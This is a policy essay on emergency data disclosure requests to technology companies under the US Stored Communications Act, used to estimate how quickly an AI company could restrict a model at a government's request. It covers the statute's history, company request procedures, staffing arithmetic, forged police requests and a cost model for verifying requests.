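# Police emergency data requests to technology firms as a measure of how fast governments and AI companies could act together

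## Emergency disclosure under US law and what its speed is meant to show

In an emergency disclosure request, an authority, usually the police, asks a technology company to hand over a user's data without a court order, saying that someone's life or physical safety is in danger. In the United States, companies answer these requests under an exception in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that otherwise forbids them to disclose what their customers write and store. Large firms keep a response desk, a team that receives, checks and answers requests from authorities at any hour.

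Police emergency data requests may help show how fast an AI company could act if a government needed one of its models restricted that same night. There is little direct evidence. Some times are known for the June 2026 order to suspend two of Anthropic's Claude models, but one case cannot show what is usual. Police emergency requests are far more common, and some of them have known times too (Microsoft once answered in 45 minutes). They share an important feature with the AI case, in that an outside official makes an urgent claim and company staff must decide whether to act on it before they can check it fully. The resemblance may not go much further. Copying a few records from a database is a smaller act than withdrawing a product that customers depend on, so the speed of data disclosure predicts the speed of a model restriction only as far as the two involve the same steps. The law fixes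 several of those steps for data requests.

### The ban and the ladder

Section 2702 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, begins by barring companies that offer email, messaging or storage to the public from knowingly divulging the contents of their customers' communications to anyone. It also bars them from knowingly giving a government body records about those customers, though subsection (c)(6) lets them give the same records to private parties.

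The statute distinguishes contents from records throughout. Content is the body of an email, the text of a message, or an image. Non-content data is what a company uses to open a channel, route a message or bill a customer, according to Tyrangiel's March 2013 testimony for the Justice Department, *Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies Before the U.S. House Judiciary*. It can be more useful than content when time is short. Her example was a suspected serial killer who sent a newspaper reporter a map with an X marking the location of a body. Investigators recognised the mapping website and obtained from it the IP address of the user who had made the map. The user's internet provider then supplied a street address, and police made the arrest without anyone having to read a message.

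Outside emergencies, police compel disclosure through legal process, which section 2703 arranges as a kind of ladder:

- A subpoena, which many agencies can issue with a signature and no judge, reaches basic subscriber data: name, address, connection records, length of service, IP address and means of payment.
- A court order under section 2703(d) reaches further records, such as the addresses a person has emailed. A judge may grant it only on "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to think the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
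- A warrant reaches content, and a judge must find probable cause first.

As written, the statute still lets police obtain stored content more than 180 days old without a warrant. But Connolly (2018), in *You've Taken All You Can Bear*, reports that most technology companies have insisted on a warrant for content since *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision. In the House Judiciary Committee's *ECPA (Part I)* (2013), Congressman Bobby Scott complained that a single email could fall under several legal standards over time, depending on whether anyone had opened it and where it was stored.

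Police who need a higher level of legal process must spend time obtaining it and then wait for the company to answer. Federal law set no deadline for that answer, even to a warrant, as Littlehale (2015) told the same committee two years later. Richard Littlehale, who ran the technical unit of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, said responses ordinarily took weeks or months.

### The exception, phrase by phrase

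Two clauses let a company disclose data without the usual legal process. Section 2702(b)(8) covers the contents of communications, and section 2702(c)(4) covers customer records. Their wording is now nearly the same. A provider may disclose to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

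"Good faith" requires the provider's staff to honestly believe that the emergency exists, even if they turn out to be wrong. Soghoian (2011), in *The Law Enforcement Surveillance Reporting Gap*, observed that this belief typically rests on a police officer's statement that there is an emergency. Staff can therefore answer quickly, because they can decide from the documents submitted without investigating the crime. The process also depends heavily on whether the person asking really is a police officer.

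The danger must be one of "death or serious physical injury to any person". Fraud, data theft and property damage do not qualify, however urgent. The person in danger can be the account holder or someone else, so a company may disclose data from a suicidal user's account to help find the user, or from a suspect's account to help find a victim.

In section 2702, "without delay" describes the emergency, which must be of a kind that cannot wait. It does not set a deadline for disclosure, so a company that takes three days to answer does not violate the section. CCIA's *New Google Transparency Report Sheds Light on Emergency Requests* (2013), a post by a trade association of technology firms, describes such emergencies as cases where the government has no time to get a warrant from a magistrate. The clauses also cover only communications or information "relating to the emergency", which would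 not ordinarily include ten years of someone's email.

Section 2711 defines a "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States, a state, or a political subdivision of a state. This includes a county sheriff or a health department but not the French police, so foreign police have gone through American agencies. In the second half of 2006, the Justice Department received six disclosures that it had sought for foreign governments in emergencies, according to a letter to Congress from Hertling (2007). The figure was again six in the next year's letter, from Benczkowski (2008).

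The most important word in the emergency exception is "may", because section 2702 permits a provider to disclose but does not require it to. Congress drafted the consent exception the same way, and Tyrangiel complained that a company could refuse to give police a crime victim's own emails even when the victim had consented in writing.

A company that discloses is well protected from legal claims. Section 2703(e) bars lawsuits against a provider for supplying information in accordance with a warrant, subpoena or "statutory authorization", and section 2707(e) makes good-faith reliance on such an authorization a complete defence to civil and criminal claims. The Act sets no penalty for refusing. A cautious company lawyer can therefore defend either decision, and the speed of the response depends on the company's policy and staffing.

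### How the wording loosened

Congress added the emergency exception in October 2001, through section 212 of the USA PATRIOT Act, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Soghoian dates it to 1986, but the closest provision in the original Act let a company pass on contents that it had come across by accident and that appeared to concern a crime. The 2001 version was stricter than today's because a provider had to believe "reasonably" that there was an "immediate" danger. Congress may also have meant it to lapse, since the notes in the U.S. Code (2010) mark changes that section 212 made to the chapter's headings as temporary.

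A year later, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 rewrote the content clause. It replaced "reasonably believes" with a good-faith belief, removed the word "immediate", and expanded the permitted recipients from law enforcement agencies to any federal, state or local governmental entity. Some of the pressure for these changes came from the companies. According to a House committee report quoted by Soghoian, providers had found the "reasonably believes" standard too difficult to meet and might hold back information in emergencies as a result.

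Congress did not change the records clause, so from early 2003 until March 2006 a company needed stronger grounds to give police a customer's address than to give them the customer's messages. In 2006 the USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act applied the looser wording to both clauses and added a duty to report to Congress.

### What the Attorney General counts

Section 2702(d) requires the Attorney General to report each year to the House and Senate judiciary committees the number of accounts whose contents the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures. The report must also summarise the basis for disclosure where the investigation closed without charges. Dan Lungren, who proposed the requirement, said he had found no abuse of the emergency exception but thought it could be abused in future. In 2015 Congress extended the count to customer records.

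The early reports are letters of a page or two. Hertling gave 17 accounts for July to December 2006. Seven investigations had closed without charges: four concerned bomb threats, two of them to public buildings, and three concerned death threats. Benczkowski gave nine accounts for 2007, and then corrected the earlier report, saying that the department had received eleven disclosures in late 2006 and not thirteen. The first letter contains no thirteen. (Its seven closed cases and six foreign ones do add up to that number, which may be the explanation, but he did not offer one.)

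Soghoian later obtained the report for 2009, the latest year in the series he made public, under the Freedom of Information Act. According to his account in PogoWasRight's *Warrantless emergency surveillance of internet communications by DOJ up 400%*, the department took eleven months to release the two-page document. Techdirt's *DOJ Had 400% More Emergencies That Required Immediate Warrantless Info From ISPs?* (2011) listed the figures for 2006 to 2009 as 17, 9, 17 and 91 accounts. Techdirt wondered whether officials had stretched the meaning of "emergency". We cannot tell from the counts, and comparisons with 2006 are unreliable because that figure covers only half a year.

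The official reports also miss most emergency disclosures. Verizon told Congress in 2007 that it had received 25,000 emergency requests in the previous year, about 300 of them from federal agencies. Soghoian concluded that the reports undercount emergency disclosures by several orders of magnitude. That is right about total volume, but the two sources count different things. Verizon's figure includes requests from state and local police, who made nearly all of them, and presumably many requests for phone records. The reports of that period covered only contents disclosed to the Justice Department. Verizon's 300 federal requests are more comparable to the department's 17 accounts, though requests for records could explain a good part of that gap too.

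The larger gap for measuring speed is that section 2702(d) does not require anyone to report times. The Attorney General must give Congress a count of accounts, but nobody has to tell Congress how long the police took to ask, how long a company took to answer, or how many requests a company refused.

### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Police have long wanted Congress to require providers to disclose data in emergencies, which the law now only permits. Littlehale argued for this in December 2015 on behalf of an association of state investigative agencies, while opposing a bill that would have required a warrant for all stored content. His main objection was that the exception lets the provider judge whether a situation is an emergency, even though the officers on the scene know more about it.

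He described an AMBER Alert, the public alarm that American police raise for an abducted child, during which his unit traced a lead to a post on a social media site. The company agreed that the situation was an emergency but refused to release records because its policy was never to do so without legal process. In another case, in March 2015, someone threatened a mass attack on a high school in a large Texas city and posted a picture of an assault rifle. The platform declined to use the emergency exception and asked for a search warrant before releasing content. By late April investigators had found that the sender had used a free virtual private network, a service that hides a user's IP address. Its operator replied two and a half weeks later that it deleted its logs within 48 hours.

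The Texas case is good evidence that delay can cause logs to be lost. It is weaker evidence for requiring platforms to disclose data, because Littlehale did not say how much of the delay came from the platform's refusal and how much from the investigators' own work, and the logs could have been saved only by an answer within about two days. On whether a faster answer would have shortened the abducted child's ordeal, he said, "We'll never know." The AMBER Alert case came from his own unit's work, and he had also asked other agencies what obstacles they met. This is a reasonable way to identify problems, but it is a poor way to measure how often they occur.

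In the first half of 2013, Google received 119 emergency requests affecting 175 users and granted 81% of them at least in part. CCIA used these figures in the industry's reply to argue that the system worked. It said that most requests succeeded and that the 23 or so that failed did not meet the statutory threshold. Police could still take those requests to a judge, or correct and resubmit them. The argument is that someone other than the requesting officer should review an emergency request because no judge has, and only the company is in a position to do so. But Google itself decided which requests fell short, so its refusal rate cannot show that the refusals were correct. Figures from a company that cooperates are also no answer to a complaint about companies that refuse on principle.

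Privacy advocates also worry about what officials do when nobody checks them. They can point to the FBI's "exigent letters", which agents used to get telephone records quickly. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in the *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010) that the practice circumvented the statute and in many cases violated it. This counts against compelling companies to disclose data, which would remove the last check before they hand it over. But it gives little support to leaving disclosure to their discretion either, because the phone companies were free to refuse the letters and the practice still continued.

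How much compulsion would speed up disclosure is less clear than either side suggests. Warrants are already compulsory, yet by Littlehale's own account companies took weeks or months to answer them. He blamed understaffed compliance offices and the lack of a commercial reason to improve staffing, and said most of the people he dealt with there were willing to help. If he was right, a duty to disclose would make little difference without a time limit and enough staff to handle requests. The European Union has set an eight-hour limit for emergencies. American law still leaves emergency disclosure voluntary. Section 2702 remained in the Code under its old heading of voluntary disclosure in the April 2026 text carried by PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*.

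### Five points on the clock

"How fast did the company answer?" has more than one correct answer, depending on when the clock starts. Five points are enough to keep the answers apart:

1. The official decides to ask.
2. The request arrives at the company.
3. The company verifies that the request is genuine.
4. The company decides what to do.
5. The act takes effect: police have the data or, where a government has asked for an AI model to be restricted, users can no longer reach it.

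Companies can measure turnaround time, which runs from the second point to the fifth, but end-to-end time, which starts at the first point, matters to the person in danger.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A fourteen-year-old boy does not come home from football practice, and his phone is off. A friend shows a detective a message from a stranger's account offering him a lift that afternoon.

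| Point | What happens | Time | Minutes since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision to ask | The detective decides to ask the messaging company who is behind the account | 21:00 | 0 |
| 2. Arrival | She has found the right web form, registered and obtained her supervisor's approval; the request reaches the company | 21:40 | 40 |
| 3. Verification | An employee rings the police department on a number he looked up himself, and confirms that she works there | 21:55 | 55 |
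| 4. Company's decision | A reviewer accepts that the boy is in danger and approves the account's IP addresses and its messages to him, but not the rest of the mailbox | 22:05 | 65 |
| 5. Effect | The detective downloads the file | 22:20 | 80 |

The company's turnaround time is 40 minutes and the end-to-end time is 80. Half the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the boy, so a faster response desk would not have shortened that half. Littlehale described a real case of this kind of delay, the abduction of a four-day-old baby in Nashville. His agents spent a significant amount of time trying to reach providers to declare an emergency, then calling again to confirm that their requests had arrived. They lost more time after receiving an answer, because a provider's phone records did not make clear when the critical calls had taken place.

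At 22:20 the invented detective still needs a street address. The file contains an IP address, which only the internet provider can match to a street address, as in Tyrangiel's example of the map. She decides to ask the provider at 22:25. If this second request also takes 80 minutes, she has the address at 23:45, two hours and 45 minutes after she first decided to ask, although each company can truthfully report a turnaround of 40 minutes.

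If the reviewer instead refuses at 22:05, the detective must get a warrant from a judge and return with it, which starts a second wait for the same data. An average turnaround time that covers only granted requests excludes her case.

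## How a request moves through a company, and who staffs the desk

In the example of the missing boy, 40 minutes passed before the request reached the company. If the stranger had used an Apple account, the detective would have spent part of that time filling in Apple's *Emergency Government / Law Enforcement Information Request*, the form that Apple requires from any officer who wants data urgently. She gives her agency, rank, phone numbers and official email address, and the same details for a supervisor. She describes the emergency, including when and where it arose and when she became aware of it. Then she enters an identifier for the account, such as a phone number or a device's serial number, and lists the data she wants. In a note beside that last field, Apple asks her to keep the list short, because more data takes longer to find and produce. She emails the form to Apple's mailbox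 for emergencies.

Apple therefore has a record of when each officer learned of the emergency and when the form arrived, but it publishes only counts. If officers enter clock times and not just dates, these records would show how long police take to send a request after learning of an emergency.

Other large platforms ask for similar details. Google requires a sworn officer to complete its form and explain how prompt disclosure might prevent the harm. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* directs police to an online system that they can enter only with a government email address. Snap's *Information for Law Enforcement* limits emergency requests to sworn officers writing from an official domain.

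| Firm | How the request arrives | What the officer must supply | Danger required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Form emailed to an emergency mailbox | Supervisor's contact details, an account of the emergency, the data wanted | Imminent danger of death or serious physical injury |
| Google | Emergency form | Account identifier, the data wanted, how disclosure might prevent the harm | Imminent threat of death or serious physical harm that the normal process is too slow to address |
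| Meta | Online request system | Direct phone number, account identifier, categories of data, date limits | Imminent harm to a child, or risk of death or serious physical injury to anyone |
| Snap | Request from an official email domain | Username, or another identifier that may locate the account | Threat of imminent death or serious bodily injury |

All four policies use the word "imminent", although Congress took the similar word "immediate" out of the statute. The companies are free to restore this stricter test. Twilio, which carries calls and texts for other firms' apps, requires only "danger" in its *Law Enforcement Requests Guidelines*, as the statute does. The difference could matter to the detective, because a boy who is hours late after a stranger offered him a lift is plainly in danger, but a strict reviewer might want more evidence before calling that danger imminent.

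Apple's form and its *Legal Process Guidelines* for police outside the United States also list threats to the security of a state or to critical infrastructure as emergencies. This does little for American police, because Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025) for the United States mention only danger to people, which is all that the emergency exception covers. An attack on a power grid would qualify in the United States only if it put someone at risk of death or serious injury.

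Apple, Meta and Snap state no response time for emergencies in these guidelines. Apple asks police to wait ten business days before following up on an ordinary subpoena or warrant, but waives this where life is at risk. Meta says only that officers who do not use its online system should expect a longer wait.

### From the mailbox to a decision

A response desk must first separate urgent requests from ordinary ones. Apple uses a separate mailbox and a fixed subject line, and Twilio has officers choose "Emergency" from a menu. Outside California office hours, police can also phone Apple's Global Security Operations Center. Snap (2016) gave sworn officers an emergency phone number, but only for threats of imminent death or injury. Officers who phone know that somebody has seen the request. In the Nashville abduction, Littlehale's agents had to call back to find out.

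Staff then check that the officer is genuine. Apple tells officers on the form that it may contact their supervisor if it produces information, so part of this check can come after the data has gone out. A call at that stage doesn't delay the answer, but it comes too late to prevent the disclosure.

The reviewer next judges the danger from little more than the officer's description, which some officers exaggerate, according to *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2015). Salgado, who then oversaw Google's responses to government requests, told Congress that some officials sent emergency requests because they were easier than legal process. As evidence, he said that when Google refused a request because nobody's life was at stake, it was not unusual for legal process to arrive shortly afterwards.

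This fits his explanation, but an officer with a real emergency whom Google had wrongly refused would also go to a judge as fast as possible. Salgado did not say how often either case occurred. He argued that a refusal need not cause much delay, since federal magistrates can approve a warrant by telephone at any hour. That answers only part of Littlehale's complaint, which was mostly about how long companies took to respond once they had the warrant.

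### What goes out, and what waits

Once a reviewer accepts the emergency, the company decides how much to disclose. Google says it tries to narrow requests that ask for too much. Meta promises in *Government Requests for User Data* to produce only information "narrowly tailored" to each request. Police often need little data in an emergency. Apple reports that emergency requests generally seek details of a customer's connections to its services. Connection logs with IP addresses are small files.

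Sometimes the company can disclose less than the officer expects. Meta is making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger, so that only the people in a chat can read it. If the stranger had written to the boy in such a chat, Meta could give the detective the stranger's IP addresses and a log of the messages, but not the messages themselves.

Apple sends its answer to the officer's official email address and leaves the police responsible for preserving the evidence. Snap attaches a signed certificate of authenticity to records for American police, which should spare an employee from testifying about them. The detective needs a warrant for the rest of the mailbox, but while she gets one she can ask the company to preserve the account under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act. Apple then takes a single copy and keeps it for 90 days, which can be extended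 once by another 90.

Users usually learn about an emergency disclosure late, if at all. Apple notifies them after 90 days, unless a court forbids it, the case involves danger to a child, or Apple thinks notice could get someone hurt. Meta normally warns users before it hands over their data, but in an emergency it tells them once the emergency has passed. Snap reserves the right not to notify users. Disclosure is considerably faster because notice, preservation, the warrant for everything else and the call to the supervisor can all wait until the police have the few records they need that night.

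In the last step, the company records the outcome. Apple files each emergency request under one of three outcomes: it provided data, had none to provide, or rejected or challenged the request and provided nothing. It counts an amended request as a new one. If an officer's first request fails and a fuller one succeeds an hour later, Apple's record would presumably show one rejection and one disclosure, but not the hour's delay.

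### Who does the work

Meta gives the fullest description of its staff. Its Law Enforcement Response Team reviews every request individually, whether it is an emergency or comes with legal process. The analysts are trained in Meta's policies and the rules for government requests, and in-house and outside lawyers support them. Apple has a trained team in its legal department and describes "a dedicated team available around the clock" for emergencies. Neither company says how many people do this work.

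Microsoft appears to use on-call staff rather than a night shift. After a terrorist attack in London, Microsoft's *Responding to lawful requests* quoted its president, Brad Smith, as saying that a global team was "on call 24/7" and had checked and answered a legal order in under 30 minutes. On-call staff can sleep at home with a phone beside them. This costs less than a night shift and works well while requests are rare, but staff take longer to start on each request.

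Some of the people in charge used to work for the government. Salgado was a senior counsel in the Justice Department's computer crime section before he joined Google. That background probably speeds up reviews, because a former prosecutor knows what a genuine request looks like. It may also make a reviewer more likely to trust the police. TSPA's *Law Enforcement Response*, a guide from an association of people who do this work, recommends a team with varied skills and backgrounds. It also advises companies to have an emergency form ready.

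Companies can outsource parts of the desk's work. Twilio receives its requests through a portal run by an outside vendor, Kodex. Others have long paid law firms for help. Albert Gidari, a partner at the law firm Perkins Coie, had worked with wireless carriers, internet providers and online companies for more than 15 years, including representing them in their responses to government requests. In *Written Testimony of Albert Gidari* (Gidari, 2010), he told Congress that the volume of requests was overwhelming these companies. More than 10,000 American agencies had the power to issue subpoenas, and only Google published a count of the requests it received.

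Smaller firms often have nobody whose main job is handling government requests. *Judge, Jury… Service Provider?*, a guide for prosecutors by Remy, Hansen and colleagues, warns that a small provider may lack the staff or legal knowledge to respond, and that its lawyer may need someone to explain the Stored Communications Act. The guide advises assuming good faith at first and sending a polite reminder. That is sensible with a warrant but not much help to a detective who needs data for an emergency that evening.

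Many of these firms get too few emergency requests to justify a night shift. Tumblr, the blogging service, received 119 government requests for user information in the first half of 2024, of which 13% were emergencies, according to its owner, Automattic. That is about 15, or one every twelve days. Anthropic reported no emergency requests for the second half of 2025. A firm with so few can put one employee on call or pay a law firm to answer the phone, but whoever answers may not remember what to do.

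### The load at the large firms

Apple received 3,343 emergency requests worldwide in the second half of 2025 and provided data in 2,652 of them, or 79%. The rest failed more often for reasons such as a lack of matching data (433) than because Apple refused them (258).

Refusal rates vary widely by country. Apple rejected or challenged 10% of the 1,143 American requests without providing data, but under 2% of the 1,009 from the United Kingdom. Apple does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that American requests can come from thousands of agencies, many of which presumably send one only rarely, so more of the forms may arrive incomplete or unclear.

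iClarified's *Apple Releases Report on Government Information Requests* (2016) lists 106 American emergency requests for the second half of 2015. The 2025 figure is nearly eleven times as high, an increase of about 27% a year. We cannot tell how much of the growth came from more emergencies and how much from more officers learning that the mailbox exists.

Meta receives more requests. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) listed 374,516 government requests of all kinds worldwide for the first half of 2025, up 16.3% on the previous six months. American requests rose 8.6% to 81,064, but that only made up for an 8.8% fall in the previous half-year, recorded in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, so one period's growth is a poor guide to the trend. Emergencies were 6% of the American requests, or roughly 4,900, about 27 a day.

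Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, puts Meta's worldwide emergency requests in the same period at about 46,000. That would be about 250 a day and about 12% of all requests. Because that share would be twice the American one, I would treat the figure as rough. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the numbers for the second half of 2025 to the next half-yearly report.

A single disclosure rate is hard to interpret, as Google's older figures show. Salgado reported that Google received 171 American emergency requests in each half of 2014 and provided data in 65% of them in the first half and 80% in the second. A lower rate can mean stricter staff, weaker requests or more searches that found nothing. Salgado noted that searches that found nothing accounted for more than 26% of the American requests to Microsoft that produced no data.

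### How many people cover every hour?

Apple's 3,343 requests over the 184 days of the second half of the year average about 18.2 a day, or one every 79 minutes.

An employee who works 40 hours a week and loses about 15% of that time to holidays, illness and training is at the desk for 34 hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 ÷ 34, or about five employees.

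Whether one person on duty is enough depends on how long a request takes. Apple does not publish this, so suppose that each one needs an hour of one person's time on average. The desk then has 18.2 hours of work in every 24, and a single person would be busy 76% of the time. That sounds manageable, but emergencies do not arrive at even intervals. If they come at random and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before anyone starts: the busy share divided by the idle share, multiplied by the handling time. Here that is 0.757 ÷ 0.243 × 1 hour, or about three hours. The same model gives much shorter waits with more people:

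| People on duty at any hour | Employees needed | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 1 minute |

Apple would need about ten people to answer its present load of requests quickly, if each one takes roughly an hour. If each takes half an hour, one person on duty at a time would keep the average wait to 18 minutes, and five or six employees might be enough. Either number is small for a company of Apple's size. Meta, with 250 requests a day at an hour each, would need more than fifty people just to do the work, before counting the extra staff needed to keep waits short.

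Real requests arrive less evenly than those in the model. Microsoft answered 14 requests connected with the two Paris terrorist attacks of 2015, and requests like these are likely to arrive close together. The timing of requests also depends on the time of day in the countries that send them. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan together sent Apple 77% of its emergency requests, and nine in the evening in Tokyo is before dawn in California. A company with offices in several time zones can have each one cover its own daytime. This spares people from working at night, but it does not reduce the number of people needed, because the company still has to staff all 168 hours of the week.

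Routine requests make the staffing affordable. Apple also received 32,240 requests about accounts in the same six months, most of which could wait until morning. A team like Meta's, which handles both routine and emergency requests, can work through subpoenas until an emergency comes in.

Salgado cited this mix of urgent and ordinary work in arguing against legal time limits. If Congress set a fixed deadline for answering legal process, he said, staff would have to turn to whichever request had waited longest, even when a newer one was more urgent. This is a fair objection to a single deadline for all requests, but a much weaker one to a deadline only for emergencies, which would push staff towards the requests Salgado wanted them to answer first.

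### Why the desk can be fast

Apple's staff handle 18 emergency requests a day, so even a case that is terrible for a family is routine for them. They know the form and which records tend to help. Copying one account's connection log also doesn't disrupt the product for other customers, so if the reviewer makes a mistake, the harm is limited to one person's privacy, though it can be serious.

The decision is also largely made in advance, because the statute and the company's own policy set the test and the reviewer only has to decide whether the case meets it. The same team receives, evaluates and answers the request. Apple's and Meta's published procedures do not include escalating an emergency request to an executive.

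Apple's rules for closing accounts show what happens when one of these conditions is missing. Restricting or deleting an account is also a small act that affects a single user, but Apple requires a court order showing that someone used the account unlawfully. The only exception given in its transparency report is for cases that Apple itself has verified as child endangerment. In the second half of 2025, Apple received 78 of these requests from the United States and acted on 74. It could agree to nearly all of them because a court had usually judged the case first, and the time that took had passed before Apple received the request. If the missing person were an adult, the detective could get the stranger's IP addresses that night on her own word, but she would have to find a judge before Apple closed his account.

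## Forged requests and the time that verification takes

If a company will give a detective a stranger's IP addresses on her word alone, an impostor can get them by posing as a detective. Impostors often send forged requests from real police email accounts that they have broken into or bought. They don't need a judge's signature, and the emergency they claim gives the company a reason to answer before it has checked who they are.

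Checking that a request is real is hard because the United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that nobody keeps a validated list of the people who may send these requests. Even with a list, he said, the system would be only as secure as the least secure officer's email account. When a reviewer doubts a request, refusing it could leave someone to die, but granting it could give a customer's address to a criminal.

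### Forgeries since 2021

In April 2021, a British fourteen-year-old advertised forged emergency data requests on a criminal forum for $100 to $250 each, according to KrebsOnSecurity. By then, hackers had been sending such requests to technology companies for months. In mid-2021, Apple and Meta answered some of them with customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in the South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Criminals used data obtained through forged requests to break into victims' accounts and to extort women and minors, according to officials and investigators cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

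Discord, a chat service, also complied with a forged request in early 2022, giving an impostor the IP address history of accounts tied to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Its staff had checked the sender. In a statement printed in Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), Discord said that someone had compromised a legitimate police account.

In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned companies about an increase in forum posts that offered stolen government email accounts and lessons in using them. One forger had sent PayPal a request about a supposed child trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it, but the FBI did not explain how PayPal's staff had recognized the forgery.

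A forgery that usually fails should cost more per success, so prices might show whether such refusals have become more common, but the reported prices are inconclusive. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that one seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request by late 2024, with a refund for failures. That is at least four times the teenager's price. But Kodex's *The Modern Law Enforcement Request Response Playbook* still puts the price at $100. Kodex runs Twilio's request portal and profits when companies worry about forgeries.

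Forgers were still succeeding in 2025. Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, recounts a *Wired* investigation into a group that sells people's personal details. Charter Communications, an American internet provider, received an emergency request in the name of a Florida police officer and within minutes sent back a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address. The group had imitated the sheriff's email address and phone number and used the names of real officers. A member claimed the group had made as many as 500 such requests, but nobody has confirmed this. According to AppleInsider, the group also shared its profits with police officers who let it use their email. Checking the officer's identity would not catch requests sent that way.

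### Attacks on the portals

Companies have moved requests from email to online portals partly to keep impostors out, but impostors have gained access to the portals too. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reported that hackers were taking over police accounts on Kodex, one such portal, in October 2023. Screenshots from one account showed a page for starting requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord and others.

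In September 2025 Google confirmed that criminals had created a fake account in its police portal, according to *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (Paganini, 2025). Google closed the account and said that its holders had made no requests and seen no data (SC Media, *Fraudulent Google law enforcement portal account deactivated*). The failure was in how Google approved new accounts, and it seems to have done no harm.

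Two weeks later, someone sent a forged legal order to the registrar that managed Kodex's web address, and the registrar froze the address. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025) says that the portal was down from 8:54 a.m. to 12:47 p.m. Eastern time and that nobody gained access to customer data. Kodex's founder, the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, had said a year earlier that 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex. One forged order therefore probably closed the usual channel for police requests to dozens of companies for almost four hours.

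That forger wanted to get a service switched off, not to obtain data. Donahue had told KrebsOnSecurity that prospective customers feared forged requests to freeze or seize money in an account. A freeze can also set up a larger fraud. It looks like a small favour because it reveals nothing, and the employee who grants it may trust the same impostor when he comes back for the money.

Stolen police accounts are still being offered for sale. *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), published by the security company Dataminr, describes a seller who in February 2026 offered American police email accounts for $1,000 each and access to Kodex for $2,000. The advertisement does not prove that the accounts worked. In July, hackers published names and work email addresses from a legal database that serves British police forces. *PNLD Breach Exposes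 U.K. Police and Government Contact Details on Dark Web* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported no sign of stolen passwords, but the published details make it easier to trick named officers into revealing their passwords.

### What each check costs in minutes

Nobody appears to have published independent timings of the checks companies use, so the delays in this table are rough estimates for a real officer with a real emergency.

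| Check | Added delay | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Official email domain | Seconds | Anyone using a compromised police account |
| Account registered with the company | Seconds, or half an hour and more for an officer who has not registered | Anyone who steals an account or registers under a false identity |
| Call-back to a number the company looked up | 5 to 15 minutes, or hours if nobody answers | A corrupt officer |
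| Supervisor's confirmation | 10 to 30 minutes at night | An impostor who also plays the supervisor |
| Vetted portal shared by many companies | Seconds for an officer already vetted | Anyone with a vetted officer's login |
| Cryptographically signed request | Seconds for an officer who has a key | A corrupt officer, or a thief who can use the key |

Calling back to verify a request works only if the phone number belongs to the agency. In one recording that the hackers gave *Wired*, an Amazon employee calls to confirm a forged email. The hackers could hardly have recorded the call unless it reached them, which suggests that the employee used a number they had supplied. Amazon told *Wired* that it noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor. The FBI advises reviewers who doubt a request to contact both the sender and the agency named in the request. Calling the agency is the useful check,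 because a reply to a compromised account goes to the intruder.

A supervisor's confirmation has the same weakness, because Apple's form asks the officer for the supervisor's phone number and an impostor can give a friend's. Reader Supported News' *Apple And Meta Shared Data With Hackers* noted that Apple's guidelines already said in 2022 that the company might contact a supervisor. That wording leaves the choice to the reviewer, and the reports do not say whether anyone called before Apple answered the forged requests.

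Shared portals do much of the checking before the emergency. According to Kodex's *Law enforcement data request management*, a company should confirm that the agency exists, that the investigator is who he says he is and that the request fits his usual work. Kodex claims to have verified 150,000 investigators at 15,000 agencies, and it rates officials higher if they have a long history of valid requests. If one company catches a forgery, Kodex can warn the others.

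Kodex also claims that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut the time its team spent verifying officers by 99.9%, which would turn an hour into less than four seconds. The figure covers only the work of Coinbase's own staff, much of which Kodex presumably took over, so it does not measure how much sooner a detective gets an answer.

Signed requests would make the final check almost instant. An officer's device uses a secret key to add a code to the request, and the company tests the code with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the request, the test fails. The signature proves which key someone used, but not that the emergency is real or that the right person used the key. A key on a physical card that needs a PIN is much harder to steal than an email password.

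### When to disclose before checking

Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine. Waiting to check a genuine request harms the person in danger, while answering a forged one at once harms the customer whose data goes to the impostor. The company should act before verification when

*p* × harm of delay > (1 − *p*) × harm of obeying an impostor.

The harm of delay is smaller than the harm of a death because it counts only the extra risk during the check. If we score a death as 1,000 and a 15-minute call-back raises the missing boy's chance of dying by half a percentage point, the expected harm of delay is 5. We also assume that answering an impostor does 20 units of harm on average, since a few victims suffer violence or extortion and most suffer less.

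If the request is 95% likely to be genuine, the expected harm is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 from waiting and 0.05 × 20 = 1 from disclosing at once, so the company should disclose. At 70%, the expected harm is 3.5 from waiting and 6 from disclosing, so the company should call first. The two are equal at 80%.

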